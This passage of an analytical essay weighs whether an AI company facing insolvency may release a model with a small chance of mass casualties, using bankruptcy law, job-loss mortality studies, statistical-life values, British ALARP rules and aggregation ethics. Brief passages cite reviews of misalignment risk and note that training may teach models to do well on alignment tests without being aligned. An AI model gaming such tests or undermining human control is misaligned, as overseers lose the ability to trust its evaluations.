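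A year-long withdrawal might have had a very different outcome. During the actual withdrawal, customers could expect the models to return, and Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on older models that the order did not cover. OpenAI, its main rival, could not take full advantage because it limited the release of its own new model in late June at the government's request. But a company that says a few weeks' delay would destroy it should explain why it is so much more fragile than Anthropic was.

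### What happens to an insolvent company

In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts will usually file for bankruptcy, and its creditors must then stop trying to collect on their own. Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code generally lets the existing managers stay in charge while they try to keep the business going. The company may survive through a reorganisation, in which creditors might agree to accept less than they are owed or to take shares in place of the debt.

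Managers can also sell the business to a new owner, often at a court-supervised auction. The buyer gets the product, the customers and perhaps the staff, while the old company keeps most of its debts and uses the proceeds to pay what it can. If nobody wants the business as a whole, a trustee closes it and sells its computers, patents and furniture separately. This liquidation, usually under Chapter 7, is what the example firm faces.

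The law fixes the order of payment. A lender with a claim on a particular asset, such as a data centre, is paid first from the sale of that asset. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by some recent wages and taxes. Ordinary creditors then share what is left, and shareholders get money only if every creditor has been paid in full. If a company owes ordinary creditors $10 billion and has $6 billion left for them, they get 60 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing. People who sue the company for injuries usually rank with the ordinary creditors, so they may recover only part of what a court awards them.

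Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, went through a sale of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

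In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the old valuation. Character.AI said when it announced the auction that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A court still had to approve the sale. On paper, the investors have lost almost everything they once thought they had, although much of that value may have disappeared long before the bankruptcy. Little will change for adult users, except that a new owner will have their conversations.

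### Private loss and social loss

The investors' loss is a private loss, meaning that it falls on particular people whether or not others gain from it. The social loss is what remains after subtracting those gains. Suppose the example firm's customers would have paid it $10 billion a year but instead pay the same amount to a rival whose model is almost as good. The firm loses $10 billion in annual revenue, but society loses only the difference in quality and the trouble of switching. Society also keeps the skills of engineers who move to rivals, and the firm's chips can train another company's models.

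The investors' $100 billion is also a misleading measure of what society stands to lose, because the firm has already spent much of it. Chipmakers, landlords and staff will keep that money whatever happens to the firm, and their work is already done. The remaining possible loss to society is the future benefit of the model and the team, to the extent that nobody else would provide it.

The social loss from a firm's failure is sometimes larger than the private loss. For example, customers may lose a product they value at far more than its price and find nothing comparable from rivals. In the 2023 article, Atkinson reviews earlier research on other losses. Employment at a firm falls around a bankruptcy and stays lower for years after both reorganisation and liquidation, and workers who keep their jobs earn notably less. When a business closes, employment also falls at other businesses nearby.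 Customers may also pay higher prices because fewer competitors remain.

Given these losses, we cannot assume that all of a failed company's resources will immediately be put to equally good use. But the losses fall on identifiable people, who could be counted and in many cases compensated, and a board that pleads insolvency should be able to estimate the losses.

### What workers lose

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. The best-known evidence comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009). The paper uses earnings records to follow men in Pennsylvania who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It compares deaths up to 2006, taken from federal records, between men who left that employer between 1980 and 1986, as its workforce fell at least 30% below its peak, and similar men who had not lost their jobs in this way.

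In the first year after losing their jobs, the men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, their annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If that difference lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Their earnings fell by roughly 40% at first and were still about 15% lower after 11 years. The workers with the largest drops in earnings tended to have the largest increases in mortality.

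Firms might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and found consistent results. They excluded men who died in the year of the layoffs, because a man who died while still employed could be mistaken for one who had lost his job.

The results may not apply as well elsewhere, because Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, many of the men worked in steel and other heavy industry, and the sample contained no women. European studies, from countries with better health insurance and often smaller losses of earnings, have mixed results. Sullivan and von Wachter cite Swedish research that found higher mortality among men for up to four years and Finnish research that found no effect. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and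 mortality* (2015), a later Dutch study, estimated that a sudden closure raised older male workers' risk of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. The effect therefore also occurs outside Pennsylvania, but its size depends a good deal on who loses the job and where.

Suppose that 1.5 in every 1,000 of the example firm's 5,000 staff would normally die in a year, which makes 7.5 deaths. If the death rate rose by 50% to 100%, about 4 to 8 more people would die in the first year.

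The workforce is a realistic size, since Nolan reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026. The death rate is close to the recent national rate for Americans aged 25 to 34. It may be too high for a young, well-paid workforce with good health insurance, or too low if many of the staff are middle-aged. In the Pennsylvania study, men who had kept their jobs died at a rate of 3.67 per 1,000 a year between 1987 and 1993, when most were in their forties or fifties. Even with this uncertainty, the range of plausible answers is small.

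| Normal deaths per 1,000 staff a year | Normal deaths among 5,000 staff | Extra deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, half the assumed rate | 3.75 | about 2 to 4 |
| 1.5, the assumed rate | 7.5 | about 4 to 8 |
| 3.67, the Pennsylvania men's rate | 18.4 | about 9 to 18 |

The percentage increase is the more doubtful input. If lost earnings cause the harm, a machine-learning engineer with several job offers should suffer much less of it than a steelworker in a town where the mill has closed. But Sullivan and von Wachter found larger percentage increases among workers under 45, so the staff's youth does not necessarily protect them.

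Counting only the first year would also understate the firm's case. If all 5,000 staff lost as much life expectancy as the Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs at 40, they would lose 5,000 to 7,500 years of life in total, equivalent to 125 to 190 people each dying 40 years early. A fair assessment of the staff's losses should include this figure as an upper limit. It is close to the highest the evidence could support, because it assumes that everyone suffers like a worker laid off in a severe industrial recession and that the effect never fades.

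Across the whole economy, however, evidence suggests that mortality falls when unemployment rises. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of the United States where unemployment rose a lot during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 with parts where it rose less. An area's death rate fell by 0.5% for each percentage point that its unemployment rate rose. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in annual mortality, lasting at least ten years. Finkelstein and colleagues also surveyed more than 300 experts, of whom half had expected mortality to rise and only 27% had expected it to fall.

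The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. About three-quarters of the deaths avoided in the recession were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had a job to lose. Much of the benefit seems to have come from cleaner air, as factories and traffic polluted less. People who lose their jobs bear the whole shock, while their neighbours get the cleaner air. Closing one AI company would do little to clean the air, particularly if another company took over its data centres, so the recession study is not a good reason to lower the estimate for the staff.

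### What investors lose

Limited liability caps the investors' loss at what they put in, $100 billion in the example, but how much this hurts depends on how many people share it. If 50 million pension savers shared it equally, each would lose $2,000. If a thousand wealthy people had invested equal amounts, each would lose $100 million, and many would still be rich. The loss is worst for someone who has put nearly everything into one company, as founders and early employees often have.

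Pension funds diversify, spreading their money over many companies so that no single failure can do much harm. If a fund has 1% of its assets in the example firm and the firm fails, the fund loses 1%. A retired person whose pension of $30,000 a year depended entirely on that fund's value might then lose $300 a year. For someone on a small pension, such a loss could mean going without something that matters, but it would not destroy their retirement. Investors also bought their shares knowing that they could lose the money.

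Diversification protects investors from a firm's failure only if their other investments hold their value, and in the AI industry they may not. Fortune reports that Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, and that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in one quarter. A pension fund that held both companies would be less diversified than it looked, because Anthropic's failure could also lower the value of the fund's Amazon shares.

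### A failure that starts a crash

The case for counting very large losses depends on one firm's failure spreading to the wider economy. An AI company that fails stops paying for computing power. The companies that built data centres for it may have borrowed to do so, and their shares fall along with those of the chipmakers that supply them. If investors conclude that the whole industry is worth less than they thought, the fall spreads to the funds that hold most people's savings. Households that feel poorer spend less, and firms with no connection to AI lay off staff.

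Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth and $15 trillion of foreign investors', and cut US economic growth by about two percentage points. The Fund's January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* considered a milder case, in which AI share prices fell moderately and credit became harder to get. It estimated that this would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points, or a little under half a trillion dollars of output.

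If the example firm's failure raised the chance of Gopinath's crash by two percentage points, the expected loss of wealth would rise by $700 billion, seven times what the firm's own investors stand to lose. On this estimate, the risk of a crash matters far more than the direct losses.

But the fall in wealth overstates the harm. When share prices fall, the data centres and the engineers are still there, and later buyers pay less for the shares. The real damage is to output and jobs. If a crash cut growth by two percentage points, an economy the size of America's would lose about $600 billion of output in the first year. Raising the chance of such a crash by two percentage points would therefore have an expected cost of $12 billion that year. A long slump would make the expected cost several times larger, and other countries would suffer too, but the total would probably be well below $700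 billion.

A crash could also kill people. At the Pennsylvania men's death rate, an increase of 50% to 100% would mean roughly 1,800 to 3,700 extra deaths in the first year for every million workers who lost long-held jobs. The study of the Great Recession offers only limited reassurance, because it compares areas with one another and would miss any harm that a stock market collapse did to the whole country at once. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite research on almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which associates small recessions with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. The calculation should include these deaths too, multiplied, like the lost output, by the chance that the firm's failure would cause them.

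That chance is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading was about 5% of the $35 trillion in Gopinath's estimate, and the example firm's $100 billion is less than 0.3% of it. A single failure could cause losses on that scale only by ruining lenders and suppliers or by changing investors' minds about the whole industry. A company that failed because demand for AI had collapsed might well cause such losses. But the example firm would fail because it alone withheld a model. Its customers would move to its rivals, so investors would have less reason to sell the rivals' shares.

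## Measuring the risk and setting it against the loss in numbers

A company's accounts and payroll show most of what its investors and staff stand to lose, but not the danger to the public. Someone has to estimate that danger and then find a way to compare a chance of deaths with a sum of money.

### Expected deaths and added risk

The expected deaths from an accident are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The example firm's release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, so it causes 1,000 expected deaths. The term is a little misleading because the figure is an average. The release will almost certainly kill nobody, and otherwise it will kill 10 million. If 10,000 firms each made a release like this one, about one of them would cause the accident, so the average would be about 1,000 deaths per release.

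Only the risk the firm adds counts. If other companies' models already create a 100 in 10,000 chance of the accident and the release raises it to 101 in 10,000, the added risk is 1 in 10,000. The added risk can exceed the danger of the firm's own model, because it includes the extra danger from rivals' models if the release frightens those rivals into skipping safety tests.

The loss of life on each side can be compared without putting a price on it. On the most pessimistic assumptions about job loss, the firm's 5,000 staff would lose up to 7,500 years of life in total if it closed. If each of the 1,000 expected victims would lose 40 years, the release would cause the loss of 40,000 years, more than five times as many. The staff lives it might save therefore cannot justify the release, and the case for it has to rest on the $100 billion.

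### Estimates for the industry as a whole

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how likely AI was to cause various kinds of harm. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

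Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their average estimate was 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With sensible and affordable precautions, the three estimates above fell to 12%, 12% and 7%. The risks overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

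The experts' estimates also can't be put straight into the example firm's calculation. The definition of catastrophe treats $100 billion of losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. By that standard, the example firm's own failure would almost count as a catastrophe. An expert who answered 20% may have been thinking of a cyberattack that ruins banks and kills hardly anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across different kinds of harm.

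They also point out that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts and have no track record as forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a disaster that kills 800 million people. The stricter definition explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

All these figures describe the whole industry, and no survey shows what share of the danger comes from one release. If that share were one part in 2,000, a number invented for illustration, the tournaments' figures would imply an added risk of between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 570,000, and between 40 and 1,400 expected deaths. The example firm's 1,000 expected deaths fall within that range.

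Two American states have also decided how large a disaster must be before AI developers have special duties to plan for it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it that year, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. The example firm's accident would kill 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 people. Dividing each law's dollar threshold by its number of victims implies a value of about $20 million per victim in California and $10 million in New York, much higher than in the Delphi study. But the thresholds only determine which dangers a developer must deal with, and falling below them does not make a danger acceptable.

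### A firm's estimate of its own risk

The firm that built a model usually knows the most about it, so its own estimate of the risk may be the only detailed one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". It describes severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in this one.

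Words like "low" are hard to use in a calculation. One person might reasonably call a 1 in 1,000 chance of the example firm's accident low, and another might say the same of 1 in 100,000. The first means 10,000 expected deaths and the second means 100.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of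 the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access when it studied a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's February report had called this risk very low, based mainly on a survey of 16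 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

A company has a motive to underestimate a danger if a higher estimate would put it out of business. But its estimate may be too low even if everyone there is honest. Suppose five firms have built equally dangerous models, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger. The firm that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release its model. The models that reach the public will therefore tend to be more dangerous than their makers believe.

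Companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists safety measures that he says cost Anthropic a lot, including strong safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. This is some evidence of good faith. But Anthropic could afford these measures, whereas the example firm would have to accept its own dissolution.

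Replacing the firm's staff with independent experts would help only partly, because, according to AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

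Doubt about an estimate should raise the estimate. Suppose the example firm is 99% confident that the chance of an accident is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that its tests have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The average of the two figures, weighted by the firm's confidence in each, is about 1 in 9,900. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% chance that the tests missed something. A board that wants to use the figure of 1 in a million therefore needs a model that has passed its tests, and tests reliable enough to make a serious mistake extremely improbable.

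### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare expected deaths with a financial loss by using the value of a statistical life, which prices small reductions in many people's risk of death, not the life of any particular person. For example, 100,000 people might each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying on a road. If each of them would pay $142 for a barrier that removed the risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million.

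The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that as the current American figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises the figure each year as prices and incomes grow, and it went from $9.1 million for 2012 to $13.2 million for 2023.

People reveal how much they value safety when they choose between a safer job and a better-paid dangerous one, or decide whether to pay more for a safer car. These choices involve small risks, and the people who make them get something in return. An official who uses a figure based on these choices to evaluate a new road barrier is in effect spending people's money on safety at roughly the rate they would spend it themselves.

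### Gross disproportion

British law requires companies to make risks as low as is "reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the meaning of the phrase from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company may refuse a safety measure only if it shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. It must therefore adopt some measures that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject, because their costs somewhat exceed their benefits.

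There is no formula for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the cost is too high. HSE lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the regulator's evidence to a public inquiry in 1987 about the Sizewell B power station. The cost may be up to three times the benefit where the risk falls on workers. Where it falls on the public, the factor is 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. The factor rises with each person's risk and with the severity of a major accident.

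HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft, works through the case of a chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000. The benefit of removing the risk is each total multiplied by the annual chance and by 25 years:

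| Harm prevented | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 × £140,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £11,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

Because an explosion would be so serious, the checklist multiplies the total by 10. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £82,000 to remove the risk. It would have to justify using a smaller factor, and a larger one is unlikely.

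The result may seem low for an accident that kills 20 people, especially since HSE also says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. At the chemical plant's odds, preventing 150 deaths would be worth only about £47,000, or £470,000 with the factor of 10. Spending £1 million is therefore obviously proportionate only if the explosion is much more likely than the accident at the plant. People who find a disaster horrifying may assume, without noticing, that it is also fairly likely.

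### Whether a firm can plead that it cannot pay

Neither HSE's principles nor its checklist makes an exception for a company that cannot afford a measure. The comparison uses the cost of the measure, regardless of how much money the company has. Suppose the chemical plant's owner has £10,000 and could remove the risk with a £50,000 valve. The cost is below £82,000, so the valve is reasonably practicable, even if buying it would ruin the owner.

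The owner might try to add the loss of the business to the price of the valve. HSE accepts some business losses as costs, including production lost while a company installs a measure and any lasting slowdown afterwards. But if income is only delayed, the company can count just the lost interest on it and any extra running costs. By the same reasoning, an AI company that delayed a model for six months could not count all the revenue from those months as lost if most of it would arrive later. The checklist also excludes costs to anyone other than the company, which would leave out its staff's lost wages. It does not address a measure that would close the whole business, so a company could still argue that permanent closure is an extreme case of lost production. Counting the example firm's full $100 billion is therefore generous to the firm.

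Under the checklist, a cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk. HSE's framework for such decisions, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The example firm's accident is half as likely as that but would kill 200,000 times as many people. It is hard to see how a regulator that proposed this limit for 50 deaths could tolerate it.

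HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, so the details may change, but it says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

### The example firm's calculation

Withholding the model can be treated as a safety measure that costs $100 billion and prevents 1,000 expected deaths. At $13 million a life, slightly less than the American figure for 2023, preventing those deaths is worth $13 billion. The firm's loss is 7.7 times as large, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the release. If the value of preventing the deaths is multiplied by a factor of 10, it rises to $130 billion, which exceeds the firm's loss, and the firm must withhold the model.

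The break-even chance is the probability of an accident at which the expected deaths, valued in dollars, equal the firm's loss. If the accident were certain, 10 million deaths at $13 million each would come to $130 trillion, or 1,300 times the firm's loss. The break-even chance is therefore 1 in 1,300, or 1 in 13,000 with the factor of 10. The assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, so the verdict depends on whether the factor is applied. At the current value of $14.2 million per death, the expected deaths are valued at $14.2 billion, or $142 billion with the factor, and the break-even chances become 1 in 1,420 and 1 in 14,200, so neither verdict changes.

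The result depends much less on the exact value of a life than on the assumptions that the accident would kill only 10 million people and that society would lose $100 billion if the firm closed. The table shows the result if the accident kills all 8 billion people instead, or if the net loss is only $10 billion because other companies take over the firm's customers, engineers and computers.

| Case | Loss if the firm withholds the model | Expected deaths, valued at $13 million each | The same with a factor of 10 | Break-even chance | Break-even chance with a factor of 10 |
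|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example firm | $100 billion | $13 billion | $130 billion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Smaller net loss | $10 billion | $13 billion | $130 billion | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| Human extinction | $100 billion | $10.4 trillion | $104 trillion | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10 million |

If the accident would kill everyone, the release fails by a factor of about 100 even without the British rule. If one considers the American value too high for most of the world and uses a tenth of it, the release still fails by a factor of about 10. With the smaller net loss, the release also fails without the British rule's factor, but only narrowly. The firm could still make its case by showing that its closure would cost society more in other ways. For example, a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a stock market crash would add about $12 billion of lost output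 in the first year.

The firm could raise a serious objection to the factor of 10 in the original example, because HSE developed it for British values, and £1.25 million in 2003 is only about $3 million in today's money. Multiplying that by 10 gives $30 million a life and $30 billion for the release, well below the firm's loss. Someone who applies the British factor to the American value is being more cautious than either country's officials. The firm could also argue for the factor of 2 that applies to low risks to the public, since its release would expose the average person to only a 1 in 8 million chance of death. HSE's own example is a reason to reject this second argument, but not the first, because the checklist used a factor of 10 for a very unlikely accident that would kill 20 people.

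So the calculation does not settle the original case, and a board could choose inputs that gave the verdict it wanted. HSE offers a partial remedy. It warns that estimates of rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company has no compelling case if it passes the test by less than that. If the example firm revised its estimate of the danger to 1 in 30,000, the expected deaths would count for $4.3 billion. The loss would be 23 times as large, more than the 10 times needed to pass, but the firm would fail if the true risk were three times higher than its estimate. With the American value, the firm would have to show that the chance of an accident was below about 1 in 39,000, and no AI company has published a method that could distinguish that from 1 in 10,000.

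### Deaths per job

In *Towards Quantifiable Metrics Warranting Industry-Wide Corporate Death Penalties* (Pearce, 2019), the engineer Joshua Pearce proposes a way to judge, without using prices, when an entire industry does so much harm that society should close it. He assumes that everyone has a right to life and a right to work, and that companies have a right to exist if they benefit humanity. A person has to be alive to work, so he concludes that an industry must at least employ more people than it kills each year.

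Two American industries, coal and tobacco, fail his test. Michigan Tech, his university at the time, reports that the coal industry employed 51,795 people, while air pollution from coal-fired power stations caused 52,015 premature deaths a year. The tobacco industry employed 124,342 people, while smoking killed 522,000 a year, including those who died from secondhand smoke.

The result for tobacco is clear, but coal fails by only 220 deaths. Pearce counts the miners' jobs and the deaths caused by burning the coal, but not the jobs at the power stations that burn it. Adding a few hundred of those jobs would be enough for coal to pass. The measure also doesn't account for what an industry produces, so electricity and cigarettes would score the same if they killed the same number of people per job.

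The example firm passes easily. It employs 5,000 people and its release causes 1,000 expected deaths, so the chance of an accident would have to reach 1 in 2,000 before the firm failed the test. That limit is slightly stricter than the one from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it allows 6.5 times as much risk as the version with a factor of 10. The firm would still pass if it caused 4,999 deaths every year. If it then hired 5,000 cleaners, it could cause another 5,000 deaths a year without failing. Pearce describes the test as a minimum bar, so he need not approve of these results. Passing is very weak evidence in a company's favour, although failing counts heavily against an industry.

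### Fifty certain deaths

Suppose the example firm could save itself only by doing something certain to kill 50 people. At $13 million per life, the deaths would count as a loss of $650 million, or $6.5 billion with the factor of 10. Both sums are far below $100 billion, so the act would be justified under this calculation. The same would be true for up to 7,692 certain deaths without the factor, or 769 with it. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the method also seems unfit for judging the release.

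Defenders can reply that this misuses the figures. People who would accept $142 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept $14.2 million to be killed. The sum they demand grows faster than the risk, and most people would not accept certain death for any amount. The value of a statistical life reflects only what people accept for small risks, which is where officials use it, so multiplying it by 50 certain deaths makes no sense.

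On this reply, the method suits the release much better than it suits the 50 deaths. If the victims could be anyone in the world, each person's risk is 1 in 8 million, and at $13 million a life, each would want about $1.63 to accept it. Most people run larger risks on an ordinary drive to work. The $13 billion is that $1.63 multiplied by 8 billion people, although nobody has proposed to pay them.

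But the risk is small only for each person taken separately. The method treats a disaster that kills 10 million people, or everyone, as a large number of separate road accidents. Someone who takes a dangerous job for better pay is thinking about an accident that might kill them while their family, their town and the hospital survive. We can learn very little from such choices about what people would pay to avoid 10 million deaths at once, and nothing about what they would pay to avoid human extinction.

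Other defenders of the method accept this limit and give the calculation a smaller role. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for a decision about safety, and ordinary criminal law forbids killing 50 people whatever the savings. Within such limits, officials still have to choose which risks to reduce. A government that refuses to spend $100 million on a barrier that would save one life has priced that life at less than $100 million, even if its ministers say life is priceless. Stating the price at least lets other people object to it. This is a good defence of using the method to choose between road barriers, but it gives the example firm little help. The firm would need the calculation to justify exposing the public to the risk, and these defenders say the calculation alone cannot do that.

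Defenders can also give extra weight to catastrophes, for example by raising the number of deaths to a power slightly greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, an accident that kills 10 million people counts as much as about 250 million separate deaths, so the release causes the equivalent of 25,000 expected deaths. At $13 million each, these come to $325 billion, more than three times the firm's loss. A power of about 1.13 would be enough to make the weighted harm exceed that loss. Anyone who uses this method should leave out the British factor of 10, which already rises with the severity of an accident, to avoid counting severity twice.

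The extra weight needs a justification, because a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with millions of others. A very large disaster does further harm that a count of the dead leaves out. When a factory explosion kills 20 people, the rest of the country can treat the injured, look after the orphans and rebuild. If 10 million die at once, many of the doctors and officials may be among them, and survivors may go on dying for years from hunger and disease. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. These harms are a better reason to add deaths to the estimate than a simple dislike of large accidents. A rule based on that dislike would let a thousand people die one at a time to save 900 from dying together. Choosing 1.13 or 1.2 still means guessing how well a damaged society would recover.

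## Can many lost jobs and savings add up to outweigh deaths?

The example firm's $100 billion loss is spread across many people. If 50 million pension savers own the firm in equal shares, each of them loses $2,000. A cost-benefit analysis adds these losses together before weighing them against deaths. The firm's argument depends on this step, because nobody would lose anything as bad as their life if the firm failed. Philosophers disagree about whether it is acceptable to add up small losses in this way. Their disagreement is easiest to follow when the deaths are certain, so the discussion of probability comes later.

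### Adding up every loss

Full aggregation is the view that any harm, however slight, can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it. Norcross (1997) defends it in *Comparing Harms* with a series of comparisons. Hardly anyone would say that one person's sprained ankle is worse than mild headaches for billions of people, so enough headaches outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries up to some terrible mutilation, enough cases of which outweigh a death. If every step is right, some number of mild headaches is worse than one early death, though most people believe no number could be.

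The argument needs "worse than" to be transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Norcross examines two arguments against transitivity and finds neither convincing. Anyone who accepts transitivity but not the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Norcross defends the top step, which is the most tempting to reject because death seems to be in a class of its own. He doubts that anybody could seriously think one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

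Norcross also argues that people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, yet most people don't think the government has to impose one. Nobody can tell which victims of road accidents would have lived under a lower limit, but Norcross doesn't think this matters morally. Suppose a governor kills the last survivors of a disaster in New York with a hydrogen bomb, so that nobody can ever learn who they were. Norcross thinks this is no better than rounding them up and writing down their names before killing them.

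The firm could build the same chain starting with losses of $2,000 and moving through lost houses and lost limbs to a death, so that every dollar lost from a pension would count toward outweighing deaths.

A case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes full aggregation hard to accept. As Steuwer (2021) retells it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a worker called Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save Jones is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Full aggregation implies that Jones must wait if the audience is big enough.

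### Comparing people one at a time

Under Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object on their own behalf, but they can't add other people's complaints to their own. This suggests a method called pairwise comparison, which compares individual complaints one against one and favours the person with the strongest. Jones's agony is worse than any single viewer's disappointment, so by this method the station should stop broadcasting the match.

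The method is appealing because people are separate. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis on two people in a room with equally bad toothaches. One can say that the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody in it feels twice as much. Similarly, 50 million people can each lose $2,000 without any of them being ruined.

If the release were certain to kill a particular person, pairwise comparison would forbid it, whether the firm employed 5,000 people or 5 million.

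But ignoring numbers also leads to strange results. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, compares a million people who are each about to break their left leg with one person who is about to break both. Pairwise comparison favours the one person, because two broken legs are worse than one. Scanlon seems to have recognised this problem, since *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the book that contains Jones's accident, also suggests that harms might add up when they are similar enough in seriousness.

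### Counting only the serious losses

Limited aggregation is the view that only sufficiently serious harms can add up to outweigh a graver one. Frances Kamm defended a view of this type in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), but the most popular version comes from Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). On this version, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A decision-maker discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one, then adds up the rest according to their strength. Enough people facing paraplegia can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

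Many people seem to agree. In an online survey of 532 people reported in Voorhoeve (2015), *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, 64% gave this pair of answers, 31% said that neither group could ever outweigh the death, and 4% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the general public might answer differently.

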